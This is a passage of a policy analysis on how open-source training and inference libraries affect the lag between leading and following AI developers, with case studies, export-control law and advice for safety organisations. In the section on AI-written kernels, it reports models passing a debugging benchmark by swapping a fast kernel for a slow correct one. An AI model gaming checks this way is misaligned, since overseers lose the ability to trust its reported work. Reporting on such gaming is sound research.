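The two cases below are illustrations, not estimates. Both assume that computing power quadruples each year and that the library saves the leader one month of building and makes it 1.1 times as efficient.

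| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | A large company with many systems engineers | A start-up with a few dozen staff |
| Build time saved | 1 month | 6 months |
| Efficiency with the library, relative to its own software | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| Time that the extra efficiency is worth | 1.6 months | 6 months |
| Follower's total gain | 2.6 months | 12 months |
| Leader's total gain | 1.8 months | 1.8 months |
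| Reduction in lag | 0.8 months | 10.2 months |

Six months of building is a reasonable assumption for a start-up. ByteDance's system for recovering from hardware failures represents almost ten person-years of work by the COCOMO formula, so twenty engineers would need nearly six months to write it, and it is only one part of what a large training run needs. A leader gains little from the libraries because it already employs people who could write most of the software while the company waits for its next data centre.

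The formula probably overstates the value of efficiency because it ignores improvements in training methods, which also help a developer catch up. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, the effective growth rate is twelvefold instead of fourfold. The high case then falls from 10.2 months to 7.9, and the low case from 0.8 to 0.4.

It also assumes that the developer is already using all the computing it can get. A developer that could keep its chips for longer could run the training at half the efficiency, so a 33-day run would take 66 days, a delay of about one month instead of six. But it would have to pay for twice as much chip time, and all the experiments before the main run would also take longer. A start-up that has committed half its money to a single run may not be able to afford a second month.

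Build time therefore matters more than small differences in speed, and it matters only if the developer would otherwise have been ready to train. Both *B* and *R* depend on the software a follower would have written without the library, which nobody can observe directly. The best available evidence is what particular followers used and what problems they still had.

### Trinity Large

Arcee AI resembles the start-up in the high case. VentureBeat reports that the 30-person San Francisco company committed $20 million, nearly half of the money it had raised, to a single 33-day training run. The run produced Trinity Large, an open-weight model that uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia B300s.

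Much of the software used to train Trinity Large came from other people. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) explain that they modified PyTorch's TorchTitan for the main training run and took kernels from two open projects, Liger Kernels and Cut Cross-Entropy. They adapted their optimiser, Muon, from another public repository. For reinforcement learning they used a library called prime-rl, with vLLM generating the rollouts. A partner company, DatologyAI, also used vLLM, along with Ray, to generate more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic training text.

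Partway through the run, the team switched to a newer test build of PyTorch and training became roughly 5% faster, which would save about a day and a half over a full 33 days. The team also had to search for a test build of the previous version that worked well on the B300, because early ones did not fully support it and later ones ran more slowly.

A 5% speedup hardly affects the lag. Arcee benefited more from not having to write a distributed training framework, a reinforcement-learning library or an inference engine before it could begin. If it had needed to write them, it probably would not have attempted a model of this size.

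The libraries did not prevent the most serious problem. In the first few attempts, the model sent more and more tokens to a few of its experts until others collapsed, and it stopped improving. Sirovatka and colleagues tried several remedies, but each worked only for a while. Because they were short of time, they then made six changes at once. The training recovered, but they cannot tell which changes were responsible. One of the six replaced the team's 8-bit kernels with 16-bit arithmetic, which was slower but safer.

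Arcee also had more expertise available than its size suggests. Seven of the people in the report's byline, including Sirovatka and Jaghouar, work for Prime Intellect, the company that wrote prime-rl and managed the chips for Trinity. Few start-ups can get the library's developers to help train their model, even though anyone can download the library.

Even with all this help, Trinity Large was well behind the frontier. Its first public version, which had only light post-training, scored 63% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 65% in October 2024, more than a year earlier. Training Trinity took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual approximation, roughly a fiftieth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Shared libraries let a small company train a large model, but they could not make up for the company's limited computing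 power and time.

### DeepSeek's copy of vLLM

DeepSeek is a much stronger follower than Arcee, and it has been unusually open about what it borrowed. In April 2025 it explained why it would not publish its whole inference engine. The engine had started as a copy of an early version of vLLM, made more than a year before, which DeepSeek had since customised heavily for its own models. Its training framework relied on PyTorch, and DeepSeek called the two libraries "instrumental in accelerating" its work. The praise may be partly politeness, since DeepSeek was thanking the open-source community while declining to release the code, but it had no obvious reason to say its engine came from vLLM if it hadn't.

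vLLM appeared in June 2023, and DeepSeek copied it within about ten months. By the time DeepSeek-R1 became famous in January 2025, the company had spent most of a year adapting a working inference engine. Writing one from scratch might have taken six months, or much less given how good DeepSeek's engineers were. That work would not have delayed the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, which does not need an inference engine, but it might have delayed the reinforcement learning that produced R1 or the service that offered R1 to the public.

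Measuring this benefit requires a comparison with the engine that DeepSeek would have today if vLLM had never existed. Comparing today's software would set *R* to about 1, because on at least one DeepSeek model vLLM is now almost as fast as DeepInfer, the engine that DeepSeek eventually published. That result would wrongly suggest that the library was worthless to DeepSeek.

### What other followers used

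Other developers also describe combining shared software with their own additions. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) describes an earlier model in the series that CAISI and AISI tested. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) covers a model Prime Intellect built by further training an open-weight model from Z.ai. *Apertus* (2025) describes Switzerland's public model, and *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes one of Moonshot's earlier models. It is less clear which software Alibaba used. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) cites Megatron-LM, but the citation does not show that Alibaba used it.

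| Model | Shared software | What the developer added |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | PyTorch, SGLang | slime, a reinforcement-learning library that Z.ai's researchers also published; ways to save memory; a 4-bit kernel |
| Kimi k1.5 | Megatron-LM, vLLM | Software to pass new parameters from the training program to the inference engine |
| Qwen3.8-Next | Unclear | Unclear |
| Apertus | Megatron-LM | Changes to a public supercomputer's storage, network and software |
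| INTELLECT-3 | PyTorch, vLLM | prime-rl, a library of training tasks, and a service for running code safely |
| Trinity Large | TorchTitan, vLLM, Ray, prime-rl | A way to balance work between experts and a new method of mixing documents |

The table shows that developers found the software worth using, but it doesn't show that the software shortened the lag. It does weaken one version of the sceptics' case, that serious developers write everything themselves and only hobbyists depend on the public libraries. Z.ai and Moonshot have each produced the leading open-weight model at some point in 2026, and both have used a shared inference engine for reinforcement learning.

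The table also shows followers using each other's libraries. Prime Intellect built prime-rl for its own work, and within a few months the Trinity team was using it on 2,048 chips. This sharing helps followers catch up with each other and with the leaders. A leading company that already has its own reinforcement-learning software gains less from it.

### Know-how inside and outside the code

Some know-how is very hard to get from a library. GLM-5 uses a small component to choose which earlier tokens to attend to. When Z.ai trained the model with reinforcement learning, several fast routines for making that choice, including SGLang's, gave slightly different results from one run to the next. With some of them, the model's performance collapsed after a few training steps. The team fixed this by using an ordinary PyTorch function that was a little slower but always gave the same answer. That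 function had been publicly available for years, but the team still had to discover that the choice of routine mattered.

The Apertus team had different difficulties when it trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the Swiss supercomputer Alps. Its work included overcoming slow storage and making the links between chips reliable, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). Engineers from Nvidia and HPE, two of the machine's suppliers, contributed to the paper. A public library cannot fix problems specific to one supercomputer, and most followers cannot count on that much help from their suppliers.

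Both examples support the sceptics' belief that experience matters, but they also show how it spreads. Z.ai published its discovery, so the next developer can avoid the same mistake by reading a paragraph or installing a corrected library. Much of a good training framework is know-how of this kind, such as which operations to keep in higher precision and in what order to move the data. Separating know-how from libraries therefore understates the libraries' contribution, because they are one of the main ways know-how becomes public.

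The same is partly true of distillation and other ways of learning from stronger models. Z.ai chose training problems that its previous model could rarely solve but stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could. This required access to those models, which no library could have replaced. But Z.ai still had to generate huge numbers of rollouts on the chosen problems, and an efficient inference engine made that cheaper. A developer that distils from an open-weight model depends on the engine even more, because it has to run the teacher as well as the student.

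### Studies of adoption

No published study isolates the effect of shared libraries on follower lag. A convincing study would need to compare similar developers with and without the software, but almost every developer has used the same few libraries since before the current race began.

Google's unexpected release of TensorFlow in November 2015 is the nearest thing to an experiment. *Engineering Value* (Rock, 2019) used LinkedIn records to estimate how many people with AI skills each company employed. Companies that already had many such people gained market value after the release, while companies with a lot of work that machine learning might automate did not. The study measured investors' valuations of companies, not how quickly they trained models, and other good news about AI around that time may have contributed to the gains. Still, the result suggests that free software is worth most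 to companies that already have skilled staff. If that applies to language models, the leaders may gain more from the libraries than the high case assumes.

Mozilla surveyed about 1,400 developers about a later stage, when companies put finished models to use. Of these developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Larger companies did better than smaller ones at putting closed models into production, but size made little difference for open models. Mozilla concludes that the obstacle is tooling, not the models' capability or the companies' budgets.

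The developers' answers support only part of that conclusion. Only 17% complained that the models were not good enough, while 23% named the difficulty of deploying and hosting them and 24% named maintenance. But the most common complaint, at 27%, was the cost of computing. Running an open-weight model would also take more work than using a closed one, even with excellent tools, because the seller of a closed model handles the hosting. Better inference engines would lower the computing bill and save some labour. They would put open-weight models to use sooner, but would not necessarily help any follower finish training one sooner.

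## Whether the supply could be restricted or replaced

If the libraries do more harm than good, governments could forbid people to publish or export the code, or the developers could stop sharing it. How much either measure would achieve depends on how soon followers could replace what they lost.

### US export rules

The US Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical information abroad, but they do not cover most software that is already public. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software is outside the regulations once the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website is enough. An American engineer can therefore put a faster attention kernel on GitHub without a licence, even though Huawei, which is on a US trade blacklist, can download it. Sending Huawei the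 same code privately would normally require a licence, so publishing everything is legally safer for an American company that wants to work with Chinese developers.

US export controls generally don't cover published software, but there are two exceptions. Some encryption software stays under control after publication, and so do files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make the frame or receiver of a gun. The government could in principle add a third exception for AI libraries, but it would be much harder to define because people also use PyTorch for weather forecasts and medical scans, while a gun file has one purpose. Publishers could also challenge the exception in court, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

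So far, US controls on AI software have applied to closed models. A January 2025 rule, since abandoned, covered the weights of some advanced models but excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched the models off for everybody because it could not check every user's nationality. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised that anyone in any country could run it, according to Lawfare.

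An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous and ineffective, because they try to keep particular people from information that everyone else can see. The argument is even stronger for libraries, because the source code of an inference engine is small enough to email, while a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly according to its use and exempts most freely licensed tools. A company that supplies a component for a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, must agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and technical help it needs to comply. Article 25 waives this duty for anyone who offers tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption covers PyTorch and vLLM.

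The exemption is less certain for companies that make money from a free library. Under the Act's introductory recitals, it does not cover components that their makers sell or otherwise profit from, including through paid support, although putting code in an open repository does not count as profiting from it. Start-ups such as Inferact and RadixArk could therefore have duties for the paid services they build around vLLM and SGLang. Those duties would require them to provide documentation and assistance, but not to withdraw the code.

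The Act's threshold for the largest models does not depend on the libraries either. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Better software lets more developers afford to cross that threshold, but using a faster kernel does not keep a model below it.

### The House committees' report of November 2026

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) compare Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear that the models will be harder to remove, because people can download, adapt and rename them until nobody knows where they came from.

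Their report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones: an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording a model's origin, an "AI bill of materials", systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on those models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the federal ban would allow a few waivers.

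The recommendations that Smalley and Bot Mutiny list don't mention training or inference libraries. The closest is the bill of materials, a list of a system's components that might include its inference engine, but companies could keep using whatever they listed. A contractor that had to delete Alibaba's Qwen could run an American model on the same copy of SGLang, about half of whose contributors are in China. There is some reason to treat models and engines differently, because reviewers can read an engine's source code and look for hidden faults, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way.

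Republican chairmen asked the Trump administration to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. This would probably increase the use of the libraries, because those developers would train and serve their models largely with shared software.

### Why published code stays available

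Nobody can recall code that is already public. The Apache 2.0 licence grants "perpetual" and "irrevocable" rights to copy and change the code it covers. The MIT and BSD licences contain no term that lets an author cancel the rights of someone who follows their conditions. The owners of a library can put a stricter licence on the next version, but everyone can keep using the last free one.

Copies of the code are also widely held. Git normally gives each developer the project's full history along with the current files. Universities and companies in several countries, including China, run mirrors of the main Python package index so that users do not have to download packages from abroad.

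Attempts to withdraw other open software have had little success. When the company behind Redis, a popular database, adopted a more restrictive licence in March 2024, the Linux Foundation launched a free fork called Valkey about a week later, with Amazon, Google and Oracle among its backers. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hid the source of cryptocurrency payments, and GitHub removed its code. A professor at Johns Hopkins University soon reposted it, and the Treasury then confirmed that Americans could still publish and study the code. A fork of vLLM would find sponsors at least as easily as Valkey did, because chip makers and cloud companies already pay many of the people who know the code.

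### How fast a frozen copy ages

Developers can still withhold new work, and the effect would grow each month because chips and models keep changing. The test results below suggest how far a copy would fall behind without updates.

| What the frozen copy has to run | Evidence | Loss compared with an updated copy |
|---|---|---|
| An older model on the same chip | Llama 3.1 405B on GB300, offline test, September 2025 to April 2026 | 17% of throughput in seven months |
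| A fairly new model on the same chip | DeepSeek-R1 in the same tests | 41% in seven months |
| A model released just before the freeze | DeepSeek V4 with SGLang on GB300, April to June 2026 | 80% in about two months |
| A new generation of chips | FlashAttention-2 on the H100, compared with FlashAttention-3 | About half of the attention speed |

Some of the first two gains came from Nvidia's own software, so they only approximate what a frozen open engine would lose. The last loss would be smaller over a whole training run. If attention takes 15% of the time with FlashAttention-3, going back to FlashAttention-2 makes the run about 17% longer. Sometimes the old code does not work at all. FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200, and a frozen engine cannot serve a model that uses a kind of attention invented after the engine's development stopped.

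On this evidence, a frozen copy of the libraries would stay useful for perhaps one to two years to a developer that kept its chips and copied established designs, but would become inadequate within a few months for one that wanted to run each new model on new hardware. Followers in China may lose less than this suggests, because export controls keep many of them on older Nvidia chips, where the existing kernels already work well.

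All these figures assume that nobody maintains the copy, which is unlikely. If keeping an inference engine up to date took 50 engineers at $500,000 a year each, one follower would pay $25 million a year, but ten sharing a fork would pay $2.5 million each, and a small start-up could use the fork for free. Withholding would therefore work only if nearly all the main contributors took part. Chip makers have the least reason to join, because their chips sell better when every engine supports them.

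If the largest companies withheld their work, they would keep using it themselves, so their lead over other developers would grow. Some people who worry about a close race would welcome that. But AI might not advance much more slowly at the frontier, because the companies there would lose only outsiders' contributions.

### Enforcing a treaty

An international treaty could go further than one country's export rules. If it included a ban like the one in MIRI's broadest draft, governments could fairly easily enforce it against a large shared project, because Microsoft owns GitHub, most maintainers have identifiable employers, and a library that merges almost 2,000 changes a month from hundreds of people could hardly continue in secret.

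Small projects would be harder to stop. A few researchers wrote the first FlashAttention, and they could have shared it privately with anyone they trusted. A company's internal work would be even harder for inspectors to detect, because a faster kernel lets the same chips do more training but leaves few other traces outside the building. A ban that covered only publication would give companies with private software an advantage over everyone else, so the treaty would also have to give inspectors access to those companies' engineers and code.

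China would also have to enforce the ban, because its developers now write much of the shared software and have their own sites for publishing it. Even with China's help, copies of the old code would remain on many hard drives and could be used on a hidden cluster. Limits on chips and on the size of training runs therefore look easier to enforce than limits on code.

### Huawei's Ascend chips as a test

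The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. If shared software makes Chinese chips much easier to use, it weakens those restrictions without anyone breaking a rule. Huawei's Ascend chips are the best case to examine.

The useful computing that a country gets from its chips is roughly

$$\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed of each} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Export controls mainly limit the first two. If Chinese companies had 500,000 Ascend chips and better software raised their utilisation from 20% to 30%, they would gain as much as by buying another 250,000. But utilisation rarely gets much above 50% even on Nvidia's chips, so software can't make up for limited chip production indefinitely. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China judged that China still could not make frontier AI chips on the scale it wanted.

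Some members of Congress have noticed that software affects how well chips run models. An amendment on the House Rules Committee's website (2026) proposes measuring how well certain chips run models trained on another designer's chips. Testers would record the speed and cost per token "with and without" a layer of software that helps translate the models.

Huawei's choices suggest that the shared libraries are valuable to it. In 2020 it published its own training framework, MindSpore, which could have made PyTorch unnecessary. But it still wrote an adapter that lets PyTorch programs run on its Ascend chips, and it adapted Megatron-LM too. vLLM supports Ascend through a plug-in. In each case Huawei's engineers have to supply code for the chip, but they get the rest of the library free, along with users who already know how it works. A Chinese company can then move from Nvidia to Ascend without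 rewriting all its programs.

There is some evidence that people use this support. Lee and colleagues counted downloads of llama.cpp from GitHub. Of the downloads labelled for a particular kind of hardware, 6.3% were for Huawei's CANN toolkit, compared with 5.5% for AMD and 24.3% for Nvidia's CUDA. Lee and colleagues call downloads an imperfect measure, and llama.cpp mostly runs on small machines, so the count is weak evidence about China's data centres.

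DeepSeek's release of its production code for Ascend is more relevant to data centres. DeepSeek's engine began as a copy of vLLM, so American research helped make the release possible. But withholding new American work today would not remove anyone's access to DeepInfer.

Shared software therefore weakens the chip controls, mostly by making it quicker and cheaper to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips, but it seems to matter less than how many chips Huawei can make. If the shared software hadn't existed, Huawei would have paid to develop much of it, since the company can hardly sell AI chips without such software. Libraries that run on different companies' chips also help AMD and Google compete with Nvidia, so a government that tried to make them work only on Nvidia's chips would harm American companies as well.

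### What AI-written kernels have achieved

Followers that lost access to new shared code could use AI to write replacements. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) surveys attempts to use language models for this kind of engineering, from chip design to cluster scheduling.

KernelBench, one of the standard tests, has 250 tasks in which a model has to replace some PyTorch code with a GPU kernel it writes itself. An attempt succeeds only if the kernel gives the right answers and runs faster than PyTorch's ordinary mode. The results below are for DeepSeek-R1 on an Nvidia L40S.

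| Tasks | One attempt | Ten rounds, with test results and timings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 single operations | 12% | 43% |
| 100 short sequences of operations | 36% | 72% |
| 50 complete model designs | 2% | 18% |

DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, so current models should do considerably better. The rise from 12% to 43% also shows how much a model gains when it can run its code, see what went wrong and try again.

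A kernel that succeeds on KernelBench may not improve a real library, because the baseline is weak. The benchmark compares kernels with PyTorch's ordinary mode, which runs operations one after another, while a serious developer would use a compiler or a hand-tuned kernel such as FlashAttention. Shen and colleagues advise comparing an AI-written kernel with whatever the developer would otherwise run. Meta's KernelEvolve system produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks, but its developers did not report how many were faster than the PyTorch versions. Models can also pass a test without doing the job. In one debugging benchmark, some "repaired" a fast kernel by replacing it with a simple, slow one that gave the right answers.

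Most studies also test kernels in isolation. Shen and colleagues found only three that reported gains inside an inference engine or a larger block of a model. One of them, FlashInfer-Bench, takes its tasks from records of real services and inserts the AI-written kernels into SGLang and vLLM, so its results are much closer to what a user would notice.

Large companies already rely on such systems. Meta uses KernelEvolve in production to write kernels for several kinds of chip. Google's AlphaEvolve improved how matrix multiplications are divided up in Gemini training and how jobs are assigned to machines across all of Google's data centres.

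The survey also found that nobody had yet used language-model agents to decide how often a training run should save its state, or to deal with machines that slow it down. ByteDance's ByteRobust addresses these problems. They are hard for agents to practise on, because an agent can test a kernel in seconds on one GPU but needs a large cluster to learn how thousands of machines fail.

AI may be most useful for writing kernels for chips that have little shared code. Two systems in the survey write kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. Because there are few public examples to learn from, AscendCraft writes each kernel in a simpler language and then translates it, while AscendKernelGen trains a model specifically for the task. If such systems work well, Huawei will depend less on volunteers and on other companies' engineers.

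### AI-written frameworks and engines

A kernel is only a small part of what a follower would have to replace. Nvidia researchers used coding agents to write VibeTensor, a much larger piece of software in the style of PyTorch, with its own system for calculating gradients and managing GPU memory. The researchers gave the agents general direction and relied on automatic builds and tests instead of reading each change.

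VibeTensor trained three small models on the H100 and newer Nvidia chips, though more slowly than PyTorch. Shen and colleagues repeat its developers' main warning that individually correct parts can combine into an inefficient whole. The experiment shows that agents could already reproduce the basic functions of a training framework in early 2026. It is weak evidence that they could replace PyTorch and Megatron-LM for a run on thousands of chips, since VibeTensor was not tested at that scale.

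Start-ups are trying to sell AI-written inference software. San Francisco-based Infinity raised $15 million in July 2026 for an agent called Ignition, which is supposed to get any chip running models in days instead of years. *Infinity raises $15M to make any AI chip inference-ready* (Dina, 2026) describes the plan as a challenge to CUDA. Infinity also claims a 34% gain over vLLM, but the significance of such a figure depends on the test used, as results from another start-up, Luminal, illustrate.

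Luminal uses a compiler, not AI agents, to turn a PyTorch model into code for a particular chip. Its website advertises 3.2 times the speed of vLLM, but its chart for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B on eight H100s shows 36,000 tokens a second, against 26,000 for vLLM and 28,000 for Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Nexithon Technologies' *Luminal's $29.2M Compiler Bet* (2026) points out that this is 38% faster than vLLM. Luminal doesn't give the length of the texts or the number of requests in each batch, and either could change the result.

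A lead of a third is worth having, but it may not last because, according to Nexithon Technologies, the shared engines frequently copy improvements that compilers discover. If the shared engines improve at the pace of SGLang's gains on DeepSeek V4, a private engine that is 38% faster in October may be slower than they are by Christmas unless its owner keeps working on it. Luminal's compiler, a potential replacement for the shared engines, is itself open source and so adds to the shared supply.

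### Cheaper private software and faster shared software

AI reduces the capability subsidy by making the libraries cheaper to replace. A start-up that saves $200,000 in computing costs with a free system like ByteRobust would not pay $5 million to write its own, so the subsidy is worth $200,000. If AI agents could write an equally good system for $100,000, the subsidy would fall to $100,000, and so would the start-up's loss if someone withdrew the free version.

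AI agents make a substitute library cheaper to write, but its developer must still pay to test it, which sets a minimum cost. At $2 per GPU-hour, one day of testing on 2,048 GPUs costs about $98,000, and software for a large training run needs many such days before anyone should trust it. Users of a shared library split this cost and find faults that one company's tests would miss.

The same agents also improve the shared libraries. A maintainer of vLLM can use them to support a new model or chip sooner, and every user gets the result for free. Human attention may limit this, because maintainers still have to decide which changes to accept, and vLLM already receives more proposals than they can handle. A company's private team can accept riskier changes because its code only has to work on the company's own machines.

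The leading companies could gain most from using AI models to write kernels, because they have the strongest models and the most chips for testing the code. If so, their private software will pull ahead of the shared libraries, and the libraries will do less to help followers keep up. Followers will also find it easier to manage without the libraries, since the best open-weight models are only a few months behind and can write kernels too. A ban on new shared code would probably delay followers less today than it would have in 2023, when few of them could have written an inference engine quickly.

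## Whether safety-minded organisations should contribute

Anyone can contribute to the shared libraries, so each safety organisation has to decide how much of its engineers' time to spend on them. Whether a contribution is worthwhile depends on how much it helps safety work, how much capability it gives everyone else, and how soon someone else would have made it.

| Contribution | Gain to safety work | Capability it gives others | When others would do it |
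|---|---|---|---|
| Using a library | Large, because experiments run many times faster | Almost none | Does not apply |
| Fixing a bug | Large if the bug distorts safety results, otherwise small | Small | Days or weeks for common features, perhaps never for rare ones |
| Adding a safety feature | Large if researchers can't work without it | Small, unless the feature has commercial uses | Months, or longer if companies don't need it |
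| Hardening security | Moderate, because it protects safety groups along with everyone else | Small | Often years |
| Making the library faster for everyone | Small | Large | Weeks or months |

These ratings are rough, but using a library is easy to rate because a safety group that runs its experiments on vLLM doesn't lower anyone else's computing costs.

Fixing bugs is nearly as easy to defend. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's inference service that for weeks kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens. The model sometimes answered English questions with Thai or Chinese characters. A safety test run on faulty inference software measures the effects of the fault as well as the model's own behaviour, so safety researchers need correct software as much as anyone.

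### A 2% speedup

Suppose an engineer at a safety organisation finds a way to raise an inference engine's throughput by 2%, while the world's AI computing grows 2.5-fold a year. The patch gives the engine's users as much extra capacity as they would gain from about eight days of growth:

$$\frac{\ln 1.02}{\ln 2.5} \times 365 \approx 8 \text{ days}$$

This is an upper limit for AI as a whole, because it assumes every AI chip runs the engine. If a tenth of them do, the gain is less than a day.

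The eight days are also temporary if other people would have written the same patch three months later. During those months, users get 1.8 extra days of computing (2% of 91 days). After that, they have the software they would have had anyway and keep only what they learned from the extra computing.

To decide whether to write the patch, the organisation has to compare its own gain with the harm and the cost. Let *G* be the money that the patch saves the organisation each year, *K* the money it saves everyone else, and *h* the expected harm to third parties from each dollar that the others save. If it takes *T* years for somebody else to write the patch, and writing it now costs *C* in staff time, the patch is worthwhile for safety when

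$$T\,(G - hK) > C$$

Suppose the organisation spends $1 million a year on inference and the engine's other users spend $49 million, none of it on safety. The patch saves the organisation about $20,000 a year and the others $980,000. Writing it takes three weeks and costs about $30,000, assuming labour costs $500,000 a year. The organisation saves only $5,000 in three months, so it should not write the patch even if the patch is harmless. The table changes one assumption at a time.

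| Change to the example | Organisation's saving minus staff cost | Other users' saving | Harm per dollar above which the patch is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$25,000 | $245,000 | A mistake even with no harm |
| Others would take two years to write it | $10,000 | $1,960,000 | 0.5 cents |
| A coding agent writes it for $2,000 | $3,000 | $245,000 | 1.2 cents |
| The organisation spends $10 million a year | $20,000 | $245,000 | 8 cents |
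| The patch instead cuts the cost of recording a model's internal activity by 20%, and users outside safety spend only $250,000 a year on that | $20,000 | $12,500 | $1.60 |

Nobody knows the value of *h*. Someone who puts it at one cent would write the patch in the last three cases, while someone who puts it at ten cents would write it only in the last. The most important factor is who uses the improvement. A longer wait for somebody else's version makes a contribution more important, but it can't turn a harmful one into a good one, because *T* multiplies both the gain and the harm.

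The formula does not count other users' savings as a benefit. An organisation that did count them, as a funder of public goods would, should write even the original patch unless each dollar saved caused at least about 90 cents of harm. An organisation that valued its experiments at ten times what it paid for the computing would write it if the harm were below 8 cents per dollar saved.

### EleutherAI and Conjecture

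Some people have tried both publishing and secrecy. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. It published its training library, GPT-NeoX, and in 2022 a model with 20 billion parameters.

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* gives three reasons for releasing such models. The first is that some safety research needs a large model whose internals researchers can examine. The second is that almost all the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI's paper showed that such a model was possible, since any well-funded group could then build one. The third is that society has to learn to cope with machine-written propaganda whether or not one group delays a release. However, EleutherAI would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

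*GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) admits that the release might speed up capability research. It expects the effect to be small because the leading companies already had stronger models and many groups had written their own implementations, which made this one "very fungible". The release would mainly help people with less money and infrastructure.

The point about the leading companies is convincing, but safety researchers are not the only people with less money. The start-up that offered unfiltered text adventures built its service on one of EleutherAI's models. And if the code was so easy to replace, safety researchers would soon have got a similar model elsewhere. Still, *GPT-NeoX-20B* cites several papers that earlier public releases had made possible, on the limits and ethics of language models. The benefit was therefore real, though the releases may only have made it come sooner.

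Leahy and Black then helped to run Conjecture, a safety company with nearly the opposite approach. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) lists code that trains networks faster as its first example of information presumed dangerous. Every project had to be classed as secret, private or public, and any that might conceivably advance capabilities had to start as secret. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior managers, would be fired. The policy's argument for caution is that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 21%.

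Conjecture also considered it dangerous for outsiders to know that it was using a published technique to train networks faster. Read strictly, this policy barred an engineer from reporting a bug in a fast training kernel under the company's name. That made some sense when a safety company's interest might have drawn attention to an obscure method, but it makes little sense for FlashAttention, which is already widely used. The policy is easier to defend for an unpublished discovery, since publication can't be undone. Conjecture also acknowledged in the policy that secrecy hinders research, because researchers do better work when they can discuss their ideas widely.

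### The argument over RLHF

Safety researchers have argued at length about a similar choice, whether to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as a step towards safer AI. Soon after ChatGPT's success, he defended the decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

Christiano argued that researchers have to build basic solutions before they can study how those solutions fail. More ambitious methods, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, need many of the same ingredients. He also thought other people would have developed RLHF sooner or later because it was useful. Holding it back might have backfired, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and the eventual catch-up would have been more abrupt. His "wild guess" was that this work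 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, the main critic in the comments, thought the effect was much larger. Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT alone had an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of new investment in AI capabilities. Habryka also thought it wasn't obvious that others would soon have done the same, since a year and a half after GPT-3 the only other company with an RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Christiano replied that ordinary training on good example conversations would have worked about as well, and that the public would have noticed how capable the models were by the time GPT-4 came out.

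Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka was counting all AI investment, estimated at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly towards general AI. Habryka worried even more that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race.

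When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved badly soon afterwards, Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. The evidence is weak because it relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

Christiano's most damaging concession was that the more ambitious methods meant to follow RLHF did not work well on models of GPT-3's size. They needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

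A speed patch for vLLM is easier to replace than RLHF was because many companies already pay people to write such patches, so the patch is less harmful but also less useful. Habryka recalled that people who worked on RLHF once justified it by saying it might not happen without them, which is hard to reconcile with the later defence that others would have done it anyway. An organisation makes the same mistake with a library if it assumes a long *T* when counting the benefits and a short *T* when counting the harm.

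### Recording a model's internal activity

A model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token. Safety researchers train small programs called probes to read them, for example to detect when a model is lying. They also "steer" models by changing the activations. An ordinary inference engine discards activations, so researchers often generated text with vLLM and then ran the model on that text again in slower software to record them.

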